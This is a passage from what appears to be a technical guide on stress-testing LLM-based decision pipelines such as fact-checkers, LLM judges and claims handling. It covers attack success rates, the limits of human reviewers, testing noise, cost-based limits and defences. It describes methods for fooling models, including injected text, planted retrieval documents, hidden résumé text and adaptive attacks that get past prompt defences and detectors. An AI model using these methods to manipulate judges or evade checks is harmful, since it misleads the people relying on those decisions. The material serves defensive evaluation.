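The strongest attack combined several kinds of injected text. On translation tasks, it succeeded 94.55 percent of the time when the LLM judge scored a poor translation by itself from 1 to 10, but 51.06 percent when the judge chose between that translation and a good reference translation.

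These two rates measure different things. For single answers, Li and colleagues subtracted the change in a separate quality measure from the change in the judge's score, and counted any positive result as a success, however small. An attack could therefore succeed without raising the score, if the inserted text lowered the measured quality and the judge didn't deduct points for it. The paired test is closer to a real decision because the judge has to prefer the worse answer. But it counts every failure to choose the reference answer as a successful attack, including mistakes the judge would have made without one.

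For a pipeline with a threshold, how much an attack raises the score matters as much as how often it succeeds. With GPT-5 as the judge, attacks succeeded 82.82 percent of the time on average, but the adjusted score rose by only about 1.2 points out of 10. An equivalent rise of 12 points on a 100-point résumé scale would get an applicant with a score of 60 past a threshold of 70, but not one with a score of 40.

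The wording of the judge's instructions had a large effect. Under the same attack, the small open model Mistral-7B preferred the poor translation 37.5 percent of the time with one common template and 96.25 percent with another. Li and colleagues rearranged the parts of the template to find a more robust version, which tells the judge to write its own translation before looking at the candidates. This cut the higher figure to 14.17 percent. A small change to the instructions could therefore invalidate an earlier test result, so the tester should record the exact wording.

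None of the eight defences was best in every respect. The one that stopped the most attacks breaks the text into different pieces before the model reads it. It cut the attack success rate from about 60 to 16.8 percent, but badly disrupted the scores of honest answers. Using another model to detect attacks left the success rate at 27.3 percent and rejected a third of the honest inputs.

### Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

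People who review referred cases usually see the model's recommendation, which may influence their decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

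Telling reviewers that the advice comes from a machine may not help. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate regardless of the label.

Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice, but reduce it when checking the advice is much easier than solving the problem alone. In a pipeline under attack, a judging model misled by a flawed argument may well repeat it in its explanation to the reviewer.

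Other studies found smaller effects. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online workers with no stake or expertise in the tasks. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that matched their real jobs. However, the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise alone does not guarantee protection against the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

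These experiments mostly concern medical advice, and a radiologist's error rate may not hold for a recruiter or a claims handler. They still give a pipeline's owner good reason not to assume that a reviewer will correct every error in the referred cases.

### Including reviewers in the test

The reviewers' error rate belongs in the calculation alongside the gate's. Let *c* be coverage, *s* selective risk and *h* the share of referred cases that reviewers decide wrongly. Then

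$$P(\text{wrong outcome}) = c\,s + (1-c)\,h$$

With the figures from JevAdvBench, the first term is 13.8 percent and the second is 41.3 percent of *h*. If reviewers get 5 percent of the referred cases wrong, about 16 of the 100 attacked requests get the wrong final decision. If reviewers get half wrong, about 34 do. A test that stopped at the confidence threshold would count 14 in both cases.

To estimate *h*, the tester needs the people who normally do the work, using their usual screens and time limits. Twelve reviewers might each decide 40 attacked cases, with a correct recommendation for 20, a wrong one for ten and none for the other ten. Different reviewers should get different versions of the same case, so that difficult cases don't all fall into one group. The cases without a recommendation show how well reviewers do on their own. If they are right 85 percent of the time alone and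 60 percent with wrong advice, the wrong advice probably lowers their accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

This gives 120 decisions with wrong advice. If reviewers follow the advice in 36 of them, the rate is 30 percent, plus or minus roughly 8 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because a trusting reviewer will tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. Adding reviewers therefore reduces the uncertainty more than giving the same people more cases.

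The tester should also record how reviewers reach their decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. To measure all three, the tester could ask a claims handler how much she trusts the recommendation, log whether she opens the invoice, and record whether she approves the claim. A reviewer who never opens the invoice may need more time or a better review screen. One who reads it and still accepts the wrong recommendation may need training, or the attacker's argument may persuade people as well as the model.

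A reviewer's past experience with the model may also matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a design that a tester could adapt. Participants answered four questions with an advisor who argued for the correct answer either every time or half the time, and got feedback before the final question. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations may check the next one less carefully than someone in a test where a third are wrong. The tester can therefore hide a few test cases in the normal queue over several weeks and block the resulting decisions before they take effect. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

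According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. An owner can test this in a separate group by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a first decision, then comparing accuracy and time per case with the usual screen.

Workload needs a separate test. Suppose a team handles 500 referrals a day at three minutes each, which takes 25 hours of staff time. An attacker who sends 1,000 requests as effective as those in JevAdvBench would add about 413 referrals. If the team had to clear all 913 that day with the same staff time, it would have about 1.6 minutes per case. The tester can give reviewers the same mixture of cases with three minutes per case and with 1.6, and compare how many wrong recommendations they catch. Honest customers' cases belong in this comparison too, since rushed reviewers may also start refusing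 valid claims.

The tester should also fill the queue with more cases than the team can clear and check what the software does with the rest. If the software automatically approves cases after a deadline, an attacker can get a bad claim paid even though neither the model nor a reviewer approved it.

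## Measuring the damage and setting limits

An adversarial test produces a list of inputs with the pipeline's decisions before and after the attack. The same list can yield several percentages that support different conclusions. The results of Bethany and colleagues are a good example to work through because their paper gives enough figures to recover most of the underlying counts. The counts, intervals and combined rates below are calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper.

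### How many claims a rate describes

An attack success rate should be a share of the claims that the system judged correctly before the attack. Bethany and colleagues published rates that fit this base, which is 431 claims for Perplexity (86.2 percent of the 500 tested), 412 for Verifact, 356 for ICL and 305 for ClaimBuster. But they calculated their confidence intervals as if every rate were a share of all 500 claims. Rates such as 40.34 and 19.95 percent can't be shares of 500, because those are always multiples of 0.2 percent.

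Fourteen of the 16 rates for the older word- and character-swapping attacks match a whole number of claims out of these totals, as does the full attack's rate on Perplexity (86 of 431). The full attack's rates on the other three systems differ by up to 0.05 percentage points from the nearest rate that a whole number of claims would give. The true totals behind those three rates may therefore differ by a few claims, perhaps because some requests failed.

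A smaller base means a wider interval. For *k* successes in *n* cases, with *p̂* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the 95 percent Wilson interval that the paper uses is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Fact-checker | Right before the attack | Flipped | Published margin | Recalculated interval | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
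| Perplexity | 431 | 86 | ±3.5 points | 16.5–24.0% | 69.0% |
| Verifact | 412 | 166 | ±4.3 points | 35.7–45.1% | 49.2% |
| ICL | 356 | 108 | ±4.0 points | 25.8–35.3% | 49.6% |
| ClaimBuster | 305 | 296 | ±1.5 points | 94.5–98.4% | 1.8% |

The corrected intervals are 8 to 29 percent wider but still don't overlap, so the mistake does not change the order of the four systems. The intervals account only for chance in which claims were sampled, not for variation between runs or any invalid rewrites.

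The Wilson formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The questions in JevAdvBench come from 71 scenarios, and questions about the same scenario tend to fail together, so Hu and colleagues resampled whole scenarios. This gave an interval of 43.1 to 48.9 percent around their overall rate of 46.3 percent. Treating the roughly 5,100 attacked variants as independent would have given an interval half as wide, about ±1.4 points. A tester who makes 200 résumés from 20 templates has the same problem and should resample the templates.

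### Two systems that end level

The last column of the table is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, which is the share of correct decisions that the attack flipped. For Verifact, 0.824 × (1 − 0.4034) gives 49 percent. ICL's figure is almost the same, even though its attack success rate was 10 percentage points lower, because it got 144 of the 500 claims wrong before the attack, compared with 88 for Verifact.

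Verifact is usually a better choice than ICL, although a buyer who compared only attack success rates would choose ICL. If attackers write a share *q* of the claims and the attack works as well on those as it did in the test, Verifact's accuracy is 82.4 − 33.2*q* percent and ICL's is 71.2 − 21.6*q* percent. Verifact is therefore more accurate unless attackers write more than about 97% of the claims.

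Papers don't always use the name "accuracy under attack" for this quantity. Hu and colleagues report 53.8 percent for Jev, but that average leaves out the questions Jev got wrong before the attack. Including them lowers the figure to about 50 percent, which is Jev's clean accuracy of 92.9 percent multiplied by one minus 0.463.

### Why always answering "false" looks so good

A program that always answers "false" scores 85 percent on LIAR-New because 85 percent of the claims are false. Only Perplexity scores higher without an attack, by about a point. Rewording a claim can't change the program's answer, so its attack success rate is zero and its accuracy under attack stays at 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for Perplexity. The program would therefore rank first in the study on both measures, even though it is useless for telling true claims from false ones.

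Macro F1 reveals when a classifier does well only on the most common category. Precision (*P*) for a category is the share of claims given that label that are labeled correctly, and recall (*R*) is the share of claims in that category that get the label. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so the rare true claims count as much as the common false ones. A classifier that labels every claim false has an F1 of 92 percent for false claims and zero for true ones, which gives a macro F1 of 46 percent.

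Separate rates for true and false claims are easier to interpret. The paper doesn't print them, but it gives each system's accuracy and its macro recall, the average of the two recalls. With *r*_F and *r*_T as the shares of false and true claims judged correctly,

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.85\,r_F + 0.15\,r_T, \qquad \text{macro recall} = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_F + r_T)$$

Two equations are enough to find both unknowns:

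| System | Accuracy | Macro F1 | False claims judged correctly | True claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 85% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 68.9% | 95% | 38% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 65.1% | 90% | 39% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 55.0% | 77% | 36% |

Even without an attack, all three modern systems labeled more than 60 percent of the true claims false. On a platform that removed everything its fact-checker rejected, these errors could do more harm than the attack. The figures for true claims are based on only about 75 claims, so each could be off by roughly 11 points. They also assume that the sample had exactly the same proportion of true claims as the full collection.

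ClaimBuster is missing from the table because it could also answer "not enough information". Its published macro F1 of 49.89 percent matches the result of applying the F1 formula to its average precision and average recall. The other three systems' figures don't match that calculation, so the scores may not be comparable.

The same imbalance affects the attack success rates. Of the 412 claims that Verifact first judged correctly, only about 29 were true. The overall rate is compatible with the attack having flipped all of those or none. The rate for false claims alone would be 36 percent if it flipped them all and 43 percent if it flipped none. So the paper gives a fair idea of how often an attacker can get a false claim judged true, but almost none of how often an attacker can get a true claim judged false. To measure both, a test could use 200 true and 200 false claims, report each direction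 separately, and then weight the two rates by the mix of claims the pipeline receives in practice.

### How much of the damage is chance

A pipeline can give different decisions on the same input. If each submission has a 2 percent chance of a wrong answer, ten independent submissions will produce at least one wrong answer about 18 percent of the time. Bethany and colleagues gave their attack up to ten tries per claim but report no control that resubmitted the original claim unchanged, so some of their successes may be due to chance.

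The older attacks give a rough idea of how large that part is. They flipped 1.5 to 2.2 percent of Verifact's correct decisions. If the researchers submitted each altered claim once, chance alone probably didn't cause many more errors than that per submission. At those rates, ten independent tries would flip 14 to 20 percent of correct decisions, up to half of the 40 percent reported for Verifact.

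Chance errors probably contribute less than this, because they tend to cluster on the same claims, as successful attacks do. If 4 percent of claims came out wrong half the time and the rest never did, submitting every claim ten times would produce at least one error on only about 4 percent of them. Without a control, nobody can tell whether Verifact's errors cluster this way. On Perplexity, one of the older attacks flipped none of the 431 claims, which suggests little noise there.

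A suitable control submits the unaltered claim under the same rules as the attack. If the attack gets ten submissions and stops at the first wrong verdict, the control should do the same with the original text. Resubmitting the original only once would miss most of the wrong verdicts that ten submissions can produce.

The tester should also confirm each success by sending the same version again, as Hu and colleagues did by requiring two wrong answers out of three. They needed this rule because they sent more than 1,000 versions in some searches. Even at their noise floor of 0.17 percent per call, 1,024 independent calls would produce at least one chance error 82 percent of the time.

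That floor comes from four wrong answers in 2,388 calls, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.43 percent. It is probably too low for Jev's questions as a whole, because the researchers measured it on questions that Jev had just answered correctly twice, a filter that would already have removed many unstable ones.

Confirmation shows what the attack caused. The owner may also want the unconfirmed rate, because an attacker may need only one lucky verdict for a post to go live, whether or not the wording would work again. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of harmful requests in which making the model's output more random barely changed the average success rate of a single try, except at the highest settings. But the chances of success varied much more from one request to another. A single-try average can therefore stay flat while a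 persistent attacker's chances improve.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, which should make its answers repeatable. But according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models on its Azure service.

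Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, as saying that the main cause is the changing load on the server. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but customers can't control which batch a request lands in.

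The tiny difference in scores changes the model's choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small open model on the same text, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19 percent, and every change happened where the two leading scores were almost equal. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing.

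A rate of 0.19 percent per token adds up over a long answer. In another of their comparisons, 53.8 percent of complete answers to maths problems differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes. Most of these differences won't change the verdict, but a judging model that reasons at length has more chances to diverge than one that answers with a single word. The noise also depends on input length. With batches of 8 or 16, about half the steps shifted slightly for texts of 384 tokens, and none did for texts of 512. A tester who measured noise only on 512-token texts might wrongly conclude that there is none.

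Caching can separately cause the same request to get different answers. Servers often store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way, as requests to a classification pipeline usually do. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared reused work with fresh calculations, sending requests one at a time to rule out batching. Each method repeated its own answers exactly, but in 20 of 1,300 comparisons on school maths problems, one method got the final answer right and the other got it wrong. Reuse corrected some answers and made others wrong, with no detectable effect on average accuracy. A tester who sends one claim ten times in a row may therefore see less variation than the live service produces.

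That study's first scoring program accepted only the answer format that the prompt had asked for, so it marked many correct answers wrong and inflated the number of flips roughly fourfold. This mistake is easy to repeat, so before counting a flip, the tester should check that the decision changed and that the software didn't just fail to read the answer.

Measured noise varies so much between systems that a figure from one is of little use for another. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini, the model inside Verifact, to choose between two good answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. At the default temperature, 13.3 percent of choices went against the majority for that task. Eight tasks had no such flips, and another eight had flip rates above 20 percent. The test was hard because the answers were deliberately close in quality. Their order also varied between trials,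 so some flips may reflect the order. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

At the other extreme, *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) ran a small Google model 1,000 times on each of 100 contested moderation cases at a temperature of 0.1. No decision changed, although the model's reasoning was unstable in half the cases. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) falls in between, with 93 to 97 percent of labels staying the same when its judging model was rerun at temperature zero. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more disagreement than rerunning them, so a noise control has to use identical wording.

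Typed decision models are fairly stable, but their probabilities still vary when a request is repeated. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), five such models received the same 50 requests twice. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so 96 percent of the time. The average shift in probability ranged from 0.007 to 0.039 across models. With a confidence gate at 0.8, a shift of that size can send a case near the gate to a person one day and execute it automatically the next. The noise control should therefore record each case's route as well as its verdict.

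Some serving software can make answers repeatable by running more slowly, and *LLM-42* (2026) lists evaluation runs and safety audits among the requests that need this. Repeatability helps a tester isolate the effect of an attack. But if the live pipeline runs without it, customers and attackers will still get answers that vary from run to run, and the tester has to measure that variation in the live pipeline.

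### An average attack and the best one available

Of the two main figures for Jev, the 46.3 percent average over methods fits an attacker who picks a method without knowing which ones work. The other, the 91.5 percent of questions that at least one method broke, comes closer to an attacker who can keep switching methods until one succeeds.

An average over methods also depends on which methods the researchers included. Methods that apply to more questions carry more weight in the 46.3 percent. Giving all twelve methods equal weight would lower that figure to 43.8 percent, and adding a dozen useless attacks would roughly halve the average without making Jev any safer. The worst-case figure can't fall when a tester adds a method, if the questions stay the same.

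The worst-case rate, at 91.5 percent, is lower than the 92.0 percent for the direct command alone because the two rates cover different questions. The review discarded 31 percent of the direct-command variants because the correct answer might have changed, and that method's rate excludes the affected questions. The worst-case rate still includes them if any other method produced a valid variant, and for some of these questions, every remaining variant failed. A tester who replaced each discarded variant with a valid one would probably find a higher worst case.

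Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing. Their example of an invalid comparison is a medical trial that measures three-year survival on the old treatment but two-year survival on the new one. Comparing Jev's 46.3 percent with Verifact's 40.34 percent is a similar mistake, because the first is an average over methods and the second is based on the best of ten tries with one method.

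### From rates to expected harm

An attack success rate doesn't tell the owner how much an attack costs. That also depends on how many attacks arrive and what each error does. Take an insurer that automatically pays or refuses small claims. Let *N*ₐ be the number of fraudulent claims written to fool the pipeline, *N*ₒ the number of other fraudulent claims and *N*ₕ the number of honest ones. The pipeline pays shares *v* and *u* of the two kinds of fraud and refuses a share *w* of the honest claims. If a wrong payment costs *C*ₚ and a wrong refusal costs *C*ᵣ,

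$$\text{expected cost} = (N_a v + N_o u)\,C_p + N_h w\,C_r$$

The share *v* is larger than the attack success rate, because the pipeline would have paid some fraudulent claims anyway. If it pays 10 percent of fraudulent claims without an attack and the attack turns 40 percent of the correct refusals into payments, *v* is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46 percent.

Suppose the insurer gets 10,000 claims a month, of which 9,800 are honest, 150 are ordinary fraud and 50 are adversarial. A wrong payment costs $300, and a wrong refusal costs $50 in staff time and lost business. A second pipeline halves the attack success rate but refuses twice as many honest customers.

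| | First pipeline | Second pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40% | 20% |
| Adversarial claims paid | 46% | 28% |
| Honest claims refused | 2% | 4% |
| Wrong payments a month | 38 | 29 |
| Wrong refusals a month | 196 | 392 |
| Expected cost a month | $21,200 | $28,300 |

The more robust pipeline costs $7,100 more overall. It saves $54 for each adversarial claim but loses $9,800 through extra refusals, so it is cheaper only if attackers send more than about 180 claims a month.

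The result depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. If a wrong refusal cost less than about $14, the second pipeline would already be cheaper with 50 adversarial claims. Attack frequency is also uncertain. One of the few available measurements, an estimate that about 1 percent of résumés contain hidden text, covers only one kind of attack. An owner without data can repeat the calculation for 10, 50 and 500 attacks a month and see whether the preferred pipeline changes. Attacks are also likely to become more frequent once one works, since people who get paid tend to try again and may tell others.

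Money is a poor measure of some harms. A wrongful rejection may deprive an applicant of a career at no cost to the employer, so a formula based on the employer's costs would allow any number of them. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which tested systems that advise on struggling students, raises the related concern that if a pipeline gives different outputs for identical input, two students with the same record can get different recommendations, and an auditor can't reliably reconstruct why. An owner can set a fixed limit on such harms instead of pricing them.

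### Writing the limits down before the test

Owners should set limits and choose how to measure attack success before anyone sees the results. The same experiment on Jev gives an attack success rate of 32.3 percent if discarded variants count as failed attacks, 46.3 percent under the main protocol and 91.5 percent in the worst case. An owner who chose the measure afterwards could decide whether to pass or fail a 50 percent limit.

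Hu and colleagues give two example limits for a service with a confidence gate. At most 10 percent of attacked requests may end in a wrong automatic action, and the gate must still pass at least 60 percent of the answers. Jev narrowly breaks both limits, with 13.8 and 58.7 percent. Of the nine models compared, only CLM stays within both, but it got only 51.3 percent of the unaltered questions right. It could meet the limits because the gate test used only questions that each model had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Any set of limits therefore needs a minimum for performance on unaltered inputs, or a poor pipeline can qualify.

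The insurer can derive its limits from the harm it is prepared to accept. If it can bear ten wrong payments a month from attacks and expects at most 50 adversarial claims, the pipeline may pay no more than 20 percent of them. The first pipeline's 46 percent clearly fails, and so does the second's 28. A full set of limits for this insurer might look like this:

| What the tester measures | Limit | What it prevents |
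|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fraudulent claims paid | Below 20%, including the interval | More than ten such payments a month |
| Ordinary fraudulent claims paid | At most 10% | A pipeline that resists attacks but misses plain fraud |
| Honest claims refused | At most 2% | A pipeline that passes by refusing everything |
| Unaltered claims whose decision changes within ten submissions | At most 1% | Customers who get a payment by resubmitting |
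| Extra cases sent to staff per 100 attacks | At most 40 | A queue too long for careful review |

"Including the interval" in the first row means that the upper end of the 95 percent interval must stay below the limit, so the size of the test matters. A pipeline that pays 12 of 100 adversarial claims just passes, because the interval reaches 19.8 percent. If it pays 6 of 50, the rate is still 12 percent, but the interval reaches 23.8 percent and the pipeline fails. Even if it pays none of 100 claims, a true rate of up to 3.7 percent remains plausible. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, an owner would have to run about 380 cases without a failure.

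The written plan should also specify which attacker each limit applies to, including what feedback that attacker gets and how many tries, and whether the limit covers one attack method or the best of several. It should specify what happens after a failure, for example that staff approve every payment until the pipeline passes. Otherwise a failed test can end in a discussion about whether the limit was too strict.

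## Choosing defences and testing them again

When a pipeline falls outside its limits, the owner has to change it. Most defences protect one stage against one kind of attack, and an attacker can switch to another kind, so the owner should work out what each defence leaves unprotected before adopting it.

| Defence | Stage it protects | What it should stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
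| Comparing extracted text with the visible page | Intake | Hidden text | False or persuasive text in plain view |
| Simplifying the text | Search and judging model | Complicated or hedged wording | Planted evidence and simply worded arguments |
| Judging documents separately, then voting | Judging model | A few planted documents | Many planted documents, or a search that misses the evidence |
| Separating instructions from data | Judging model | Injected commands | Arguments and false facts |
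| Deciding without outsiders' comments | Judging model | Anything in those comments | Text in the main record |
| Using several different models | Judging model | Weaknesses that few of the models have | Errors that most of them share |
| Confidence gate | Threshold | Hesitant wrong decisions | Confident wrong decisions and overloaded reviewers |
| Fewer tries and less feedback | The whole pipeline | Trial and error on the live system | Attacks rehearsed elsewhere |

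### Simplifying the text before it enters

Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each claim in direct language before passing it to the four fact-checkers they had attacked. They instructed GPT-4o to keep the facts and remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers.

| Fact-checker | Attack success rate | With the simplifier | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65% |
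| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 48% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 40% |

These are large reductions for one extra model call per claim, but the paper doesn't report accuracy on unaltered claims with the simplifier in place. A simplifier that removes qualifiers can turn a true claim into a false one, for example by changing "The drug might cause liver damage" to "The drug causes liver damage."

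Even a small loss of clean accuracy could cancel the simplifier's benefit. If attackers write 5 percent of the claims Verifact receives, the simplifier's protection adds about 0.8 percentage points to Verifact's overall accuracy. A simplifier that also lowered clean accuracy by one point would lower overall accuracy.

The paper also doesn't describe an attack on the defended pipelines. The readability scores it gives for the claims before simplification are those of the rewrites that had already succeeded, which suggests that the researchers simplified those rewrites and resubmitted them. A real attacker would get feedback from the defended pipeline and could keep whichever rewrites still worked, even without knowing about the simplifier. Some of the earlier successes may also have been due to luck, and would have failed on a second submission even without the simplifier. Rerunning the ten-try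 attack on the defended pipelines would show how much protection the simplifier provides.

The simplifier is also a new stage in which a language model reads the attacker's text, so it needs its own row in the pipeline map and its own test with injected commands.

### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

Old attack texts are a biased sample because the tester kept only those that worked on the undefended pipeline. Almost any change to the pipeline will break some of them, even if it gives no protection. A tester can measure this effect by making a harmless change, such as rewording the judging model's instructions without altering their meaning, and counting how many old attacks stop working. If the harmless change stops 30 percent of them and the defence stops 50 percent, much of the defence's apparent protection may come from changing the pipeline at all.

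An adaptive attack avoids this bias. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes it as an attack that researchers build after the defence is complete, using everything they know about the defence.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that a test described as adaptive can still be too weak. Nearly all published defences had such tests by then, up from almost none in 2017, yet the researchers got past all 13 that they examined. One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, and often targeted the one or two components that a complicated defence depended on. The researchers conclude that adaptive testing can't be fully automated, because each defence needs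 its own attack.

Their 13 defences protected neural-network classifiers whose internals the attacker could read. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem with 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some added wording to the prompt, and others trained the model on known attacks. Against two of the prompt defences, old attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against one of the training defences, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 96 percent.

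Separate detectors did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth 71 percent of the time. One of the three was PromptGuard, which had found only 5 of the 100 altered résumés in the intake comparison. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The test of DataSentinel, another detector, comes closest to a classification pipeline. The attacker had to get past the detector and make the model do a different classification task, such as detecting spam instead of judging sentiment. The model did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

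These rates overstate what an ordinary applicant could do. The researchers deliberately allowed the attacks a lot of computing power, and the program that attacked the detectors could see their confidence scores. Most of the other tests concerned harmful answers or software agents that take actions, not classification. In a separate contest within the study, over 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected subset. The contest shows that someone could break each defence, but not how likely any one person was to do so.

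Wang and colleagues provide evidence from actual decisions. They first replayed the 75 comments or sets of comments that had fooled Jev, then reran their attack on about 60 questions with each defence in place.

| Defence | Old attacks stopped | Fall in successes when the attack was rerun | Correct on unaltered questions, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 219 |
| Telling the model to disregard the comments | 55% | 30% | 220 |
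| Putting markers around the comments | 57% | 30% | 214 |
| Putting markers between their words | 49% | 24% | 215 |
| Repeating the task after the comments | 41% | 38% | 219 |
| Discarding comments that change the question's rule | 65% | 62% | 219 |

The first three defences lost about half their apparent protection. The samples are too small to rank the defences reliably, since a 30 percent drop is a fall from 20 successful attacks to 14. In the last row, the model checked whether a comment changed the rule. Eight attacks still got through, and in six of them the attacker had switched to another way of arguing. None of the five defences reduced Jev's accuracy much on unaltered questions, so a tester who checked only that accuracy and the old attacks would have approved them too easily.

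### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Certified robustness is a proof that no edit in a limited set can change the decision, which would end this contest for those edits. The usual method is randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. According to *SMSR* (2026), Cohen and colleagues introduced it for images, and Zeng and colleagues later adapted it to text by masking words at random.

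Suppose a claim has *L* words, each copy leaves *k* of them visible, and the attacker replaces *r* words. If a copy masks all the replaced words, it looks the same as before the attack and gets the same answer. The attack can therefore affect only the copies that show at least one replaced word, whose share is

$$\Delta = 1-\binom{L-r}{k}\Big/\binom{L}{k}$$

Let *p* be the share of copies that originally got the winning answer. With two possible answers, the verdict can't change if *p* − Δ is more than one half.

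In a 20-word claim with four visible words, Δ is 20 percent for one replaced word, so the guarantee holds if more than 70 percent of the copies agree. For two replaced words, Δ is 37 percent and the required agreement is 87 percent. For three, Δ exceeds 50 percent, so no level of agreement is enough. Leaving more words visible would help the classifier interpret the claim but weaken the guarantee. With ten visible words, Δ is 50 percent for a single replacement, so there is no guarantee. Software can only sample the possible copies, so in practice the guarantee has a small stated chance of error.

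Rewriting a sentence easily exceeds such limits. In Bethany and colleagues' study, the successful rewrites differed from the originals by an average of 70 to 86 single-character edits, and the originals averaged only 103 characters. The proof also assumes that the other words stay in place, so it doesn't cover inserted words. Methods that delete words at random, such as *AdaptDel* (2025), can cover insertions and deletions too, but only up to a limited number of edits, and a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word.

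A guarantee that edits won't change the verdict can also cause errors. Suppose the claim "The governor cut school funding" is true. Replacing "cut" with "raised" makes it false, but a classifier certified against any one-word replacement has to give both versions the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. Limiting the permitted edits to synonyms avoids this problem. *FlippedRAG* (2025) describes one such defence, CertDR, which protects search rankings against word substitution.

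Smoothing only the judging model is not enough to protect a whole fact-checker, because a changed word can also alter the search. The owner would have to repeat the search and the judgment for every masked copy, which could mean thousands of runs per claim.

### Guarantees against planted documents

A guarantee suits planted evidence better, because documents are easy to count. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes RobustRAG, which has the model read each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. In a simple version with ten documents, eight might lead to "false" and two to "true". An attacker who replaces two of the eight can only narrow the majority to six against four, but replacing three can produce a tie.

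More recent work extends this idea. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws random groups of three from eight retrieved documents and combines the groups using a method designed to limit the influence of corrupted ones. *SMSR* applies the masking argument to systems that store past interactions and look them up later, which would matter for a pipeline that consults its earlier cases. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) defends the search itself and gives a condition under which its protection is guaranteed.

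All such guarantees depend on how many documents the attacker controls. The default tests of *PRA-RAG* used one planted document among the eight. A random group of three then includes it 37.5 percent of the time, so most groups are clean. With two planted documents, 64 percent of groups would include at least one. In the Fact2Fiction experiments, planted documents made up between a quarter and two-thirds of what the fact-checkers retrieved. An owner should therefore compare the number of planted documents that a guarantee assumes with the number that get through in a planted-evidence test.

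Reading documents separately also makes it harder to judge claims that depend on combining several facts. Voting can only use documents that the search has found, and rewording a claim can make the search miss the relevant one. *With Argus Eyes* points out that when the search misses the relevant document, the model gets no sign of the gap and relies on what it learned in training.

### Separating instructions from data

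StruQ, a defence against injected commands, puts the operator's instructions and the outside text in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to follow only the operator's instructions. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case they tested, often with text that imitated those instructions.

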